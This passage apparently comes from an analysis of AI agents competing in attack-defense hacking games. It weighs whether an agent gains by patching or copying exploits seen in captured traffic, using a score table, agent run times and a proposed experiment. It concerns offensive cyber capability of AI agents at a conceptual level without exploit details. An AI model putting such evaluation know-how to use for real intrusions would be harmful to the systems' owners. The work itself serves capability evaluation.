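An agent can learn a flaw from an opponent only if it does not already know it. If strong agents all find the same flaws quickly, copying will matter much less. The table shows this for the ten services, when X and Y each know six flaws but share different numbers of them:

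| Flaws that both agents know | Result without copying (X–Y) | Result if X patches from captured traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80–80 | 80–4 |
| 3 | 60–60 | 60–3 |
| 4 | 40–40 | 40–2 |
| 5 | 20–20 | 20–1 |
| 6 | 0–0 | 0–0 |

The Hack The Box results offer some support for this objection. Fifteen teams solved every challenge in the 2026 contest, up from three the year before, although Help Net Security notes that the challenges had also changed.

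In the Zero Energy results, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so a test that counted only successes would rate them equal. But GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, 27.2 hours longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's. At five minutes a round, the difference is 326 rounds, more than the entire DEF CON 22 final. In a game, a slower agent could gain a great deal by copying an attack that a faster one had finished a day earlier. These times come from one unusual network, and the gaps may be much shorter for the small services in an attack-defense game.

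To find out, researchers could give several strong agents the same services in isolation and log when each agent finds each flaw. Services often have more than one flaw, so the researchers should check that the agents found the same ones. Copying would matter little if nearly all the agents found the same flaws and the gaps between their discoveries were shorter than the time a rival needs to get and use a recording. Under the rules of DEF CON 22, that time is at least 15 minutes.

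The objection would hold for those agents and services if the agents also scored about the same with and without recordings, over enough matches to rule out a difference that would change the winner.
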